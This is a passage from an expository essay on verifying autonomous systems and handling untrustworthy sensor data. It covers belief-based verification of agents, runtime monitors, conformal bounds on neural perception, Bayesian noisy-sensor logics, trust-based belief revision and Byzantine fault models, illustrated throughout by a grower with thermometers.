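Some computer scientists apply this standard to autonomous systems, meaning machines such as driverless cars and satellites that choose their own actions. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) split the question of whether such a system is correct into two: whether it makes only correct choices, given what it believes about its environment, and how accurate those beliefs are. Their methods deal with the first.

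Their main reason is practical, since nobody has the perfect model of the real world needed to prove what an action will lead to. They also point out that people judge one another this way. A driver counts as careful if she considered the information she had and competently chose the safest option she could see, even if there was an accident anyway. Regulators who certify an aircraft also tend to assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe. Engineers can inspect a program's intentions, which regulators can't do with a pilot's.

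### Checking a program's choices

The method works on systems that separate decision-making from the control of machinery. In a satellite, for instance, a control system continuously measures the fuel pressure, and another layer of software turns the measurements into simple statements such as "a thruster is broken". A program called a rational agent uses these statements to decide what to do.

The agent is a program with beliefs, desires and intentions. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing at the moment. Its beliefs are the statements it has stored or can derive by its own rules, and they may be wrong. Jiang and Naumov's trust-based belief is broader, because it also covers conclusions that nobody has worked out.

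Fisher and colleagues want such an agent never to intend to achieve a goal if it believes that doing so will eventually lead to something bad. They test programs against general rules like this one with a model checker, a tool that explores every way a program can run and reports any run that breaks the rule. They list the perceptions that could reach the agent and let the checker try every combination, instead of modelling the outside world in detail. A program that passes therefore obeys the rule whether the listed perceptions are true or false.

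Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, used this method on an agent for adaptive cruise control. The agent drives a car along a single lane and tries to reach the speed limit without getting too close to the car in front. They proved that

$$\Box(\mathbf{A}\,\text{accelerate} \to \mathbf{B}\,\text{safe})$$

Here $\Box$ means "at every moment", $\mathbf{A}$ means that the agent has just performed the action, and $\mathbf{B}$ means that the agent believes the statement. The formula means that if the agent doesn't believe it is safe to accelerate, it never accelerates. The agent could receive four perceptions: that it was safe, that the car was at the speed limit, that the driver was accelerating, and that the driver was braking. The checker tried all combinations of these, including braking and accelerating at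 once. Dennis and colleagues remark that even this may not be far-fetched, since a faulty sensor could report it.

The agent relies on separate software to determine whether accelerating is safe. The software evaluates a formula for the distance between cars and passes the result to the agent. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars avoid collisions if they accelerate only when this formula is true, and Dennis and colleagues assume that the software evaluates it and passes on the result correctly. Suppose that a programmer leaves out the distance that the car covers at its present speed during the reaction time. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a reaction time of one second, the calculated safe distance would be at least 30 metres too short. The car would follow much too closely, but the theorem about the agent's choices would still be true because the agent would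 accelerate only when it believed that this was safe.

To prove anything about outcomes, one has to add assumptions about the world. Another of Dennis and colleagues' agents controls a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. The checker showed that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. That doesn't yet mean it will find anyone. The stronger result needs three assumptions:

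1. The robot believes it sees the person exactly when it is in the same square as the person.
2. The robot believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there.
3. The person stays in one place.

These assumptions imply that the robot will find the person. This is a conditional guarantee, a proof that a plan succeeds if stated assumptions hold. The first two assumptions are that the robot's sensors and motors are trustworthy. The proof also needs the third, because without it the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

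The method can find real mistakes. Dennis and colleagues had already tested a satellite agent in simulation and on physical test equipment, but model checking showed that it lacked plans for some rapid changes. For example, news that a thruster had broken might arrive after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre. They added the missing plans. Checking took much longer when thrusters could fail, rising from ten seconds for 33 states with no failures to over an hour and a quarter for 16,609 states when any of three thrusters could fail.

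Beliefs can also depend on other agents. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) describes lorries or cars that automatically follow one another behind a leader with a human driver. A joining vehicle must not change lane until the leader has agreed, so the program lets it start only if it believes that it has received the leader's agreement. When a vehicle is joining in the middle, the leader agrees only after receiving a report that the vehicle behind the new position has opened a gap of about 17 metres. If that report is false, there will be no gap even if the joining vehicle and the leader both follow their rules.

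### A colour sensor that switches red and blue

A proof that an agent chooses correctly given its beliefs doesn't show how well the agent will do. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, compares what an agent can achieve by acting on its beliefs with what it could achieve if it knew the truth.

In Rakow's example, a driverless car called Ego approaches a junction while another car comes towards it in the opposite lane. Ego's first goal is to avoid a collision, and its second is to turn left. The cars move in steps on a small grid, and Ego needs one step to reach the junction. If the other car is fast, it reaches the junction at the same time as Ego and has moved on by the time Ego turns across its lane. If the other car is slow, it is one square behind and would hit Ego during the turn, so Ego has to drive straight on.

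Ego can't observe how fast the other car is, but it has a colour sensor and is convinced that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, which is true in this example.

A truth-observing strategy chooses each action based on the true history of some set of facts, which here includes the other car's speed. Ego has no direct access to those facts, so it can't follow one, but the strategy serves as a standard of comparison. The best such strategy turns if the other car is fast and drives on if it is slow. It never causes a collision, and it makes the turn whenever possible.

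An agent following a doxastic strategy, in Rakow's sense, chooses each action based on the history of its beliefs. The agent doesn't have to believe that the strategy will reach its goal, as it does in Jiang and Naumov's sense, so "belief-based strategy" is a clearer name for Rakow's concept.

Suppose first that the sensor switches red and blue only when the cars are at least two squares apart. At the start, Ego sees a fast red car as blue and believes that it is slow. Ego's first move is one square forward whether the car is fast or slow. The cars are then close enough for the sensor to work correctly, and Ego corrects its belief before it has to decide whether to turn. Ego therefore does exactly as well as it would if it knew the car's speed from the start.

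Now suppose the sensor always switches the colours and Ego always trusts it. The table shows what happens if Ego acts on its beliefs and what happens if it does the opposite.

| Colour sensor | How Ego chooses | Other car is slow | Other car is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong at first only | acts on its beliefs | drives on safely | turns safely |
| always wrong | acts on its beliefs | turns and collides | drives on, missing a safe turn |
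| always wrong | acts against its beliefs | drives on safely | turns safely |

In the last row, Ego does as well as if it knew the truth. Its beliefs are false in both cases but differ between them, so a fixed rule can match each belief to the right action. But as Rakow points out, this strategy makes no sense from Ego's perspective, because Ego turns exactly when it expects a collision.

The last two rows are awkward for anyone who judges agents only by their choices. Ego hits the other car in the second row even though it obeys Fisher and colleagues' rule, and never hits anything in the third row even though it breaks the rule.

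Rakow avoids both results by setting two requirements for what the paper calls an autonomous-decisive system. Every action must belong to a strategy that looks best in all the situations the agent considers possible. The agent must also do at least as well as it could by basing its actions directly on its observations. The car in the second row fails the second requirement, because the rule "turn if the sensor shows blue" uses the same observations and avoids every collision. The car in the third row fails the first requirement.

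As the example shows, a belief-based strategy can match one with access to the truth only if, by the time the agent has to choose between two actions, its beliefs differ between situations that require one and situations that require the other. If the agent is also to do what is best according to its beliefs, that action must actually work. Its beliefs can be false in other respects, and they can be false before the agent has to choose.

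An agent's beliefs may also give it no basis for choosing. If Ego is unsure whether it is one square from the junction or already there, it can't tell whether to drive forward or turn, and it is stuck like the traveller at the fork. An engineer who knows the starting position can write a rule that works, but Rakow calls the result automatic rather than autonomous, because the engineer has made the decision.

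Rakow also proves that a procedure can determine whether an autonomous-decisive system is possible, given a model of the world, the beliefs the agent can have, and its goals. If one is possible, the procedure constructs a way of forming beliefs that will work. For example, if a sensor always switches the colours, the designer could make Ego believe that a car is slow when the sensor shows red, as long as no built-in rule forbids this belief. But the designer has to know about the fault, because the procedure relies on the designer's model being correct.

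The rules that engineers build into a system have the same weakness. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, calls these rules knowledge but adds that "hard beliefs" would be more accurate, because the system cannot check them against the truth. Ego treats it as knowledge that red cars are fast, and would still do so in a town where the fast cars were blue.

### Whether a proof about choices is empty

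One could object that a proof about an agent's choices is empty if the agent's beliefs are false. Dennis and colleagues' formula requires a cruise control to accelerate only when it believes that doing so is safe. A cruise control that always believed this would satisfy the formula even as it drove into the back of a lorry.

Some of the verified rules cover only the agent's beliefs, not its actions. One of the British Rules of the Air requires two aircraft that approach each other head-on to turn right. In Fisher and colleagues' version, an agent that believes an object is approaching head-on must also believe that its own direction is to the right. An aircraft with a faulty direction sensor could satisfy this rule while turning left.

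Fisher and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantees concern a system's decisions, not its effects. Their method also makes the remaining assumptions easier to see. That the sensors are correct is one of three stated assumptions in the rescue robot's theorem, so anyone who wants to use the robot knows what to test. In a detailed model of a robot and its surroundings, the same assumption may be hidden in the code, where a reader of the result is unlikely to find it.

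The proof also helps to locate a fault. After an accident, investigators would want to know whether the system had accurate beliefs and chose badly, or chose well based on false beliefs. Fisher and colleagues call an agent "innocent" if its beliefs weren't accurate enough, and distinguish it from one that knew about the danger and went ahead. If a proof has ruled out bad choices, investigators can concentrate on the beliefs. Similarly, the grower would replace her thermometer instead of changing a good rule about seedlings.

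This reply is convincing within its scope, but taking the beliefs as given can leave a lot of software unchecked. The error at Dhahran was in converting the time, a step between the measurements and the decision, so a proof about the Patriot battery's choices wouldn't have revealed it. Someone also has to check the software that turns measurements into beliefs.

The comparison with human drivers also supports a stricter standard than the formulas express. A careful driver has to form sensible beliefs from the information she has, as well as act sensibly on them. If she ignored a brake light right in front of her, nobody would excuse her because she had acted reasonably on her belief that the road was clear. Rakow's second requirement covers this, because it compares what the agent did with the best it could have done given its observations.

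### Putting the sensor's error into the proof

A proof can include the relation between an agent's beliefs and the facts, instead of leaving choices and beliefs to be analysed separately. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) does this for systems in which a program or a person controls a physical process. It builds on an earlier logic that describes motion with differential equations. Models in the earlier logic usually let a pilot descend if the aircraft really is high enough. In the new logic, the pilot can descend based on a belief about the altitude, and a separate step models how reading the altimeter changes that belief.

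Their example is a very simple aeroplane that always climbs or descends at 1,000 feet per second. The pilot chooses one or the other, and reconsiders after at most $T$ seconds. Let $alt$ be the true altitude in thousands of feet, and $alt_a$ the altitude as the pilot perceives it. The proof assumes that the altimeter never reads too high by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$alt_a - alt < \varepsilon$$

The pilot descends only if she believes that $alt_a - T - \varepsilon > 0$. If she thinks it even possible that this is false, she climbs. Suppose that she descends. Then the proof goes as follows:

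1. By the assumption about the altimeter, $alt > alt_a - \varepsilon$.
2. By the pilot's belief, $alt_a - \varepsilon > T$.
3. So $alt > T$.
4. The aeroplane loses at most $T$ thousand feet before the pilot chooses again, so it stays above the ground.

For example, suppose $T$ is one second and $\varepsilon$ is 100 feet. If the altimeter shows 1,150 feet, the pilot may descend, because the aeroplane must be above 1,050 feet and will still be more than 50 feet up a second later. But if the altimeter reads 300 feet too high, the aeroplane is at 850 feet and will hit the ground within the second.

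The direction of the error matters too. An altimeter that reads too low only makes the pilot more cautious. An earlier example in the same paper limits how far the altimeter can read too low instead of how far it can read too high, and the proof wouldn't work with that bound.

The second step of the proof begins with a belief, but the third is a fact about the aeroplane. That inference would normally be invalid, since beliefs can be false, but it is valid here because of how Martins and colleagues model the reading of the altimeter. When the pilot reads it, she rules out every perceived altitude that is too far above the real one. So they assume both that she trusts the altimeter and that it is trustworthy to within $\varepsilon$. This lets them prove that the aeroplane is safe, whereas the cruise-control proof showed only that the car made the right choices. As with a doxastic strategy,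 the guarantee no longer holds if the data are worse than the proof assumes.

### Monitors that check the model during operation

Engineers complete a proof of this kind before the aeroplane takes off, but its assumptions have to hold during the flight. A runtime monitor is a program that checks whether they still seem to hold. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) covers ModelPlex, one method for building such monitors. A ModelPlex monitor uses sensor data to compare the controller's decisions with the verified model. If a decision doesn't fit the model, the monitor blocks it and a safe fallback takes over. Engineers use a monitor because a proof applies to a real system only as far as the model describes it adequately.

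A monitor could check the wrong thing, so a satisfied monitor is weak evidence that the system is safe unless the monitor has been proved correct. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) therefore presents a way to derive monitors from the verified model, with a proof that they are correct.

A further objection is that a monitor reads sensors too, though how serious this is depends on the fault. Suppose the altimeter in the simple aeroplane has stuck at 5,000 feet. When the pilot descends, the model predicts that the reading will fall by 1,000 feet in a second, but it stays the same, so a monitor that compares successive readings can detect the fault. If instead the altimeter always reads 300 feet too high, its readings fall by exactly the predicted amount, and the monitor does not detect the fault before the aeroplane hits the ground.

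The 2018 paper deals with part of this problem by making monitors allow for uncertain sensors and for disturbances in the parts that carry out commands. Monitors need this allowance because if each reading can be wrong by up to 100 feet in either direction, a descent of 1,000 feet can look like anything from 800 to 1,200 feet, and a monitor that accepted only 1,000 would raise constant false alarms. But the allowance can also hide a real fault. If the altimeter's error grows by 50 feet every second, each descent of 1,000 feet looks like 950, which is well within the limits. After ten seconds the altimeter reads 500 feet too high, and a monitor that compares only successive readings has raised no alarm.

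So when the readings disagree with the model, at least one must be wrong, but both can be wrong even when they agree. A second altimeter would help if it didn't have the same fault. So would a fallback that doesn't depend on the suspect sensor. In this model, climbing is safe at any altitude, so the aeroplane can climb without a correct reading, just as the grower can leave her seedlings under glass without a working thermometer. The monitor still has to detect the problem in time to use the fallback.

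### Neural networks as sensors

The altimeter proof needs a known limit on the sensor's error. Such a limit is harder to supply when a neural network estimates a car's position from camera images, because the network may be accurate on one stretch of road and badly wrong on the next. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could guarantee correct sensor data. They hoped for theorems that would hold if the data were correct, say, 98% of the time. More recent work tries to put limits on the errors of learned perception.

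*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for doing this. One runs the network on examples with known answers, measures its errors, and calculates a limit that the next error will stay within with a chosen probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the method separately to different regions of the system's states. A single limit for all regions would have to cover those where the network does worst, so the verifier would have to consider large errors everywhere and might be unable to prove that a safe car was safe.

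The researchers tested their approach on two systems. One was Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Here, a network estimated the car's state from images. The other was a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses its surroundings with lasers. The regional limits were tighter, which matters because an earlier version of the method was too cautious and its approximation errors built up quickly during verification.

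Standard conformal prediction assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, so its limits on the network's error apply only in conditions like those in which researchers measured that error. If they measured it on a dry track, the limits might not hold on a wet one, where puddles reflect the lasers. The method also needs a model of how the car moves.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead replaces the real process of perception with a surrogate model that generates observations. The surrogate takes the state of the system and some extra variables, which let it produce different observations of the same state. The verification has two parts. The first looks for failures by simulating many starting states and many values of the extra variables. If a simulated run reaches an unsafe state, the procedure repeats the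 run with more precise arithmetic to avoid mistaking a rounding error for a failure.

The second part deals with the regions that remain unresolved. At each step, it calculates limits on all the observations the surrogate could produce, then on all the actions the controller could take in response, and then on all the states that could follow. If none of those states is unsafe, the system is safe for every value of the extra variables in the permitted range, including values the simulations never tried.

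That result carries over to a real car only if the surrogate can produce every image the car's camera might deliver. If mud covers half the lens and the surrogate cannot produce such an image, the controller might do something the verifier never checked, and the proof would not apply to the car while the lens was muddy.

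## Trust as a matter of degree

A thermometer that is right on most mornings is still useful. The logic of trust-based beliefs can't express this partial reliability, because a variable is either in the trusted set or outside it. On the fourth view of what a plan may rely on, the agent weighs each reading by how likely it is to be right and judges a plan by its chance of success.

### Noisy sensors in a logic of action

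Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque developed a logic for this in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (1999). The situation calculus is a logic for describing how actions change the world, and a situation is a possible history of actions. A sensor is noisy if its reading can differ from the true value. An effector, such as a wheel motor, is noisy if it can move a robot more or less than commanded.

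A robot can deal with noise by using a limit on the error, like the one in the altimeter proof, but this ignores some of the evidence. Suppose a position sensor is never wrong by more than 2 units, and a robot takes many readings, all between 2.8 and 3.1. Using only the limit, the robot can conclude that its position is between 1.1 and 4.8. More readings between 2.8 and 3.1 won't narrow this range, though they should make the robot more confident that it is near 3.

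Bacchus and colleagues therefore give each situation a weight. The agent's degree of belief in a statement is the total weight of the situations where the statement is true, divided by the total weight of all the situations it considers possible. Each sensor also has a likelihood function $\ell(x,t)$, the chance that it shows $x$ when the true value is $t$. After a reading, the agent multiplies the weight of every situation by the likelihood of that reading there. If the reading depends only on the true value, the result is Bayes' rule:

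$$\text{Bel}_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{\text{Bel}_{\text{old}}(t)\,\ell(x,t)}{\sum_{t'}\text{Bel}_{\text{old}}(t')\,\ell(x,t')}$$

In one example, a robot assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at position 10 and 1/8 to each of positions 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its sensor is right half the time, and otherwise is equally likely to read one unit too high or one too low. After the sensor reads 11, the probabilities become 4/7 for position 10, 2/7 for 11 and 1/7 for 12, so 10 is still the most likely. After a second reading of 11, positions 10 and 11 are equally likely, at 4/9 each. Noisy movement adds uncertainty, so a robot that keeps moving without using its sensor gradually loses track of where it is.

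The likelihoods can also depend on the circumstances, in which case a reading is evidence about both the circumstances and the thing measured. Bacchus and colleagues imagine a sensor that can detect a book in a room only if the light is on. At first the robot thinks the light is as likely to be on as off, whether or not there is a book. If the sensor detects a book, the robot can conclude that the light is on. If the robot had learned only that the room contains a book, it would still put the chance that the light is on at 1/2. An agent therefore has to consider how a reading came about as well as what it shows.

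### One thermometer, then two

Suppose the chance of a hot morning is 0.2 before the grower looks at anything. The chance that her thermometer works is 0.95, and a broken one shows "hot" half the time, whatever the weather.

On a hot morning, the thermometer shows "hot" if it works, and half the time if it doesn't, which gives 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975. On a cold morning, it shows "hot" only if it is broken, with chance 0.025. After one "hot" reading, the chance that it is hot is

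$$\frac{0.2\times 0.975}{0.2\times 0.975+0.8\times 0.025}=\frac{0.195}{0.215}\approx 0.91$$

The "hot" reading should also make her rely on the thermometer slightly less. Hot mornings are uncommon, so the chance that the thermometer works falls from 0.95 to 0.88.

Now suppose she has two thermometers that fail independently, and both show "hot". She multiplies in the likelihood of each reading, and the chance that it is hot rises to about 0.997. But if they always fail together and show the same value when they do, the second reading adds no information and the chance stays at 0.91.

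The same is true if she looks twice at one thermometer. The robot's second reading counted as new evidence because its sensor made a fresh error each time, but a thermometer that broke overnight is still broken when she looks again. Bacchus and colleagues treat the independence of readings as an assumption, and note that a likelihood function can instead depend on earlier readings.

Most real pairs of instruments probably fall between these extremes. In the middle row of this table, each thermometer still has a 0.95 chance of working, but a tenth of its failures come from a fault that breaks both thermometers and makes them show the same value.

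| How the two thermometers fail | Chance that it is hot after two "hot" readings | Chance that it is cold |
|---|---|---|
| independently | 0.997 | 1 in 381 |
| one failure in ten is shared | 0.988 | 1 in 80 |
| always together | 0.907 | 1 in 11 |

So a small proportion of shared failures removes much of the benefit of the second thermometer. Adding more doesn't help much either. If the shared fault affects every thermometer she owns, three "hot" readings out of three raise the chance that it is hot to 0.989, but with more thermometers a unanimous result becomes less convincing. If she had a hundred that failed only separately, two or three would usually be broken and show "cold" on a hot morning. If all hundred show "hot", a shared fault is a serious possibility, and the chance that it is hot is back to about 0.91.

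### Judging a plan by its chance of success

Bacchus and colleagues suggest looking for programs that reach a goal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. The grower's plan is to carry the seedlings out if her one thermometer shows "hot". The seedlings die if it is cold and the thermometer shows "hot", which has probability 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02, so they survive with probability 0.98.

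Once she has seen a "hot" reading, however, the risk of losing the seedlings if she carries them out is 0.09. The two figures are consistent because the plan keeps the seedlings indoors on most mornings. She should use the 0.98 to choose a thermometer or a rule, and the 0.91 to decide what to do this morning. If she requires two "hot" readings from thermometers that fail independently, she loses a tray on one morning in 2,000. If the thermometers always fail together, she still loses one on one morning in 50.

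Bacchus and colleagues also suggest a richer model that accounts for how good or bad each outcome is. If a dead tray is as bad as a hundred missed days of sun, the grower should carry the seedlings out only when the chance of heat is above 100/101, or about 0.990. Two "hot" readings are then enough if the thermometers fail independently, but not if one failure in ten is shared.

Belle (2018), in *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, examines what it should mean for a plan to be correct when actions and sensors are noisy. Levesque's earlier standard required a plan to reach its goal from every starting world the agent considers possible. Belle also considers a weaker standard, which requires only that the worlds where the plan can succeed have a high enough total probability. In one example, an agent plans to fell a tree by chopping until it is down. The tree is thin wood with probability 0.4,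 thicker wood with probability 0.4, and metal with probability 0.2. The plan can succeed on either kind of wood, a total probability of 0.8, so it meets a threshold of 0.7 even though the agent would chop at a metal tree forever.

This weaker standard doesn't quite measure the chance of success, because a starting world counts in the plan's favour if the plan can succeed there, even if it might fail. Suppose each chop has one chance in ten of doing nothing. A plan to chop once and stop would get full credit for the thin tree, though it would leave that tree standing one time in ten. Belle doesn't think any single definition of correctness is best.

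When the sensors are noisy too, Belle requires the agent to end up sufficiently confident, for example more than 0.8 sure that the tree is at most 5 units thick. This standard is about the agent's beliefs, so a plan can meet it and still fail if the likelihoods are wrong. A grower who assumes that her thermometers fail independently will reach the same 0.997 confidence even if they always fail together.

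Such plans are also hard to check automatically. Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, study programs that choose actions by testing the agent's degrees of belief. They find that verifying these programs is undecidable in some cases, meaning that no algorithm can always give the answer.

### Trusting part of a report

An agent can partly trust a source without using probabilities. In *Belief Revision and Trust*, Hunter (2014) describes an agent that trusts a source to tell some states of the world apart but not others. The agent divides the possible states into cells and trusts the source to identify the right cell, but not the right state within it.

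Suppose that a patient believes she is well and that the jewel in her necklace is a diamond. Her doctor tells her that she has a throat infection and that the jewel is a fake. She trusts the doctor to tell sick from well but not real diamonds from fake ones, so there are two cells:

- sick with a real diamond, or sick with a fake
- well with a real diamond, or well with a fake

The doctor's report fits only the state "sick with a fake". The patient widens it to the whole cell containing that state, then picks the state in the cell that she previously found most plausible. She concludes that she is sick and that the diamond is real. A grower could use an old thermometer in the same way, trusting it to distinguish temperatures above 15°C from those below, but not 24°C from 26°C. If it showed 26°C, she would conclude only that the temperature was above 15°C, which isn't enough to justify carrying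 the seedlings out.

Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, develop this theory and emphasise that the cells represent the agent's opinion of the source, which may be wrong. The doctor, for example, might know a great deal about diamonds. They also show that a source can exploit the method. Suppose the grower and a rival each put a battery into a lamp that is bright with two good batteries, dim with one and dark with none. She believes her battery is good. The rival tests the lamp in private, and she trusts him only to tell bright, dim and dark apart. If he says his battery works, she doesn't accept it, because he might have seen a dim light and guessed. But if he says both batteries work, she believes him, because that would mean he saw a bright light. A rival with a dead battery can therefore mislead her by saying that both work.

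If the agent trusts two sources on the same point and they disagree, their reports, interpreted using Hunter's cells, may together rule out every state. He therefore adds a number for how strongly the agent trusts a source to tell each pair of states apart. When reports conflict, the agent ignores the distinctions it trusts least first, and stops once some state fits what is left of every report. For example, if a general practitioner rules out skin cancer and a specialist diagnoses it, the patient believes the specialist, whom she trusts more on that point. Hunter's original conditions on these numbers don't always produce proper cells, but Booth and Hunter later proposed a stronger condition that does.

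The method can discard too much, though, because it applies one threshold to every source and subject. Suppose the patient has the same level of trust in both doctors on ear infections and in the specialist on skin cancer. If the doctors disagree about her ear, she has to raise the threshold until she ignores both on everything, including the specialist's undisputed diagnosis of skin cancer.

*Joint Trust for Belief Revision* (Hunter and Booth, 2023) replaces the cells with a list of sentences on which the agent trusts the source. This allows for sources that are reliable in only one direction. In the paper's example, a zoo keeper watches a sick animal only on the second of two days. The manager should believe the keeper's report that the animal has eaten, but not a report that it hasn't, since the animal may have eaten on the first day. Similarly, a grower whose thermometer sometimes sticks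 at a high reading but never at a low one can believe a reading of "cold".

If another keeper watched on the first day, the manager should believe the two keepers' joint report that the animal hasn't eaten. But the formal system doesn't give this result, because it lets the manager trust a group only on sentences for which she already trusts one of its members. Hunter and Booth acknowledge that the system doesn't capture all their intuitions about joint trust.

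### Whether the error rates are themselves trusted

A grower who calculates 0.997 no longer trusts either thermometer completely. But she still trusts the figures of 0.2 and 0.95 and the assumption that the thermometers fail independently. These are also data, and they can be false. This concern dates back to at least 1969 in the study of logics of action, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wrote that the information needed to assign numerical probabilities "is not ordinarily available" (quoted in Belle and Levesque, 2018, *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems*).

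Belle and Levesque answer that the logic doesn't require exact figures, because one can state constraints that many distributions satisfy. If the grower has no idea how many of her thermometers' failures are shared, she can still conclude that the chance of heat after two "hot" readings is between 0.91 and 0.997. But if she needs that chance to be at least 0.990, she can't decide from this range whether to carry the seedlings out.

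The more ambitious reply is that she can estimate the figures from track records. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, give a logical version. Two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a condition. One had earlier said that a different patient didn't have it, but a reliable blood test later showed that that patient did. The agent concludes that this doctor may lack expertise on the condition, and so can believe the other doctor about the current patient.

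This method needs a completely reliable source, which here is the blood test. It also assumes that a source's expertise is the same in every case. The grower's thermometer violates the second assumption, because it could have been right every day for ten years before it broke last night.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reviews truth discovery methods, which estimate how reliable each source is while working out which of the sources' conflicting reports to believe. This can work well if the sources make different mistakes. But if three of five thermometers share a fault and show the same wrong value, a method that rewards agreement would rate those three as the most reliable.

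A track record must be very long to show that failures are rare. Suppose the grower wants to be 95% confident that a thermometer fails on no more than one morning in 1,000. Even if it never fails during the test, she needs about 3,000 mornings, or more than eight years. Civil aviation has required some equipment to have a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the same calculation, it would take about 340,000 years of operation without a failure to show this by testing alone.

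Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on twenty years of this problem. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, but the tester then has to rely on the test oracle, the part of the test that determines whether each result is right. If the oracle is wrong, a long record of success may contain errors that nobody noticed. The requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ each time it had to act, while the system for a proposed later reactor needed $10^{-9}$.

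Shared failures are harder still to estimate, because a thermometer that fails one morning in 20 has the same record whether it fails alone or with its neighbour. The grower has to record how often both fail on the same morning. If they always fail together, she will soon find out. But if one failure in ten is shared, she can expect two or three double failures in a year, compared with about one if the thermometers fail independently. With so few cases, she could easily mistake one situation for the other. And no record covers a shared cause that hasn't occurred yet, such as the first hard frost since she bought them.

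Littlewood and Strigini still defend the use of probabilities. They accept that nobody knows for certain that a system meets a stated failure rate, and argue that we should express this doubt as a probability too. Suppose the grower is 90% sure that her thermometers fail independently, and thinks they otherwise always fail together. Then the chance of heat after two "hot" readings is 0.987 rather than 0.997. Most of the remaining risk comes from her doubt about independence, so she would gain more by investigating that than by buying a slightly better thermometer.

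The objection is correct that degrees of confidence still require trust, now in the model that interprets the readings rather than in the readings themselves. How much this matters depends on which part of the model is wrong. If a thermometer works with probability 0.90 instead of the assumed 0.95, a single "hot" reading supports heat to degree 0.83 instead of 0.91, a moderate error. Wrongly assuming that two thermometers are independent, when they always fail together, makes the risk look about 35 times smaller than it is.

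### Comparison with all-or-nothing trust

A doxastic strategy comes with a proof that the plan works whenever the trusted data are trustworthy and the model includes every real move. The proof doesn't show how often those conditions hold. A probability does, but a plan with a 0.98 chance of success can still fail on any given attempt.

This difference grows with the length of the plan. If each of a plan's fifty steps succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the whole plan succeeds with probability of only about 0.61. With all-or-nothing trust, the proof for fifty steps is as firm as the proof for one, as long as every trusted variable is trustworthy throughout. The proof is valid, but someone who treats each of fifty sources as safe enough to trust may not notice how likely it is that at least one will fail.

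The logic of Bacchus and colleagues allows both, because it distinguishes knowledge from complete confidence. After the first reading of 11, the robot's degree of belief that it is at position 9 is zero. But if the axioms only limit the sensor's error to at most 2 units, the robot doesn't know that it isn't there. A designer can therefore prove some properties of a plan from firm limits on the error and give probabilities for the rest.

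The approaches also differ when sources conflict. Under Jiang and colleagues' definition, a grower who trusts two thermometers that disagree believes every statement. If she instead treats them as equally reliable and independent, one "hot" reading and one "cold" reading cancel out, and the chance of heat returns to 0.2. Because cold mornings are more common, she should suspect the thermometer showing "hot", which has a 0.19 chance of working, compared with 0.78 for the one showing "cold".

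Probabilities avoid contradiction only if the model allows for conflicting readings. If the grower is certain that her thermometers always show the same value, she gives a disagreement probability zero. If they do disagree, applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero, which leaves her no better off than the grower who believes everything. To get an answer, she has to give a disagreement some probability, however small.

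## Whether an agent can find out that its data are trustworthy

The grower would have no difficulty if she could tell from her data whether they were trustworthy. In world w1 she would know that it was hot, and in w2 she would leave the seedlings inside. An agent that could check its data could also meet the strict requirement that plans be based on knowledge, so it would have little need for the more lenient views. Computer scientists have worked out how much of this checking is possible in distributed systems, where many machines cooperate by exchanging messages and any of them may fail.

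### Real and fake events in one log

Suppose the grower puts a controller in each of several greenhouses. Each controller is a program with its own thermometer, a log, and a radio link to the others. In the framework of Kuznets and colleagues, each controller is an agent and its log is its local history, the sequence of events it has perceived and actions it has recorded. An event may be a reading or the arrival of a message. The controller chooses its actions based only on this history.

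The model also contains a second record, which no agent can see. It lists every event and marks it as real or fake. A fake event is one that an agent perceives but that never took place, such as a message that nobody sent. Every real event has a fake counterpart, and both leave the same entry in the agent's log. An agent's record of its own actions can also be false, so a log may show that the controller closed the vents when it actually opened them.

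An agent is correct until its first fault and faulty from then on. The faults are Byzantine, meaning that a faulty agent may do anything. Kuznets and colleagues assume that at most $f$ agents become faulty in a run, which is one complete course of events in the system. They also attribute every fault to the agent's surroundings. A faulty controller may reason well and still open the vents at the wrong time, because something outside its control has replaced the command.

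Knowledge has the same meaning as in Moses's principle, with the log as the agent's local state. An agent knows a fact only if the fact is true in every possible situation where the agent's log is the same as it is now.

### The brain in a vat

Philosophers have long asked how anyone can rule out being a brain in a vat, fed with false experiences by a machine. Kuznets and colleagues turned this question into a theorem about agents with logs. Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets (2020), in *The Persistence of False Memory*, set out the construction behind it. Take any run, stop it at any moment, and pick one controller. Then build a second run as follows:

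1. Replace every real event that the controller perceived with its fake counterpart.
2. Wherever the controller correctly took an action, let it do nothing but record the action anyway.
3. Keep all the other agents idle from the start.

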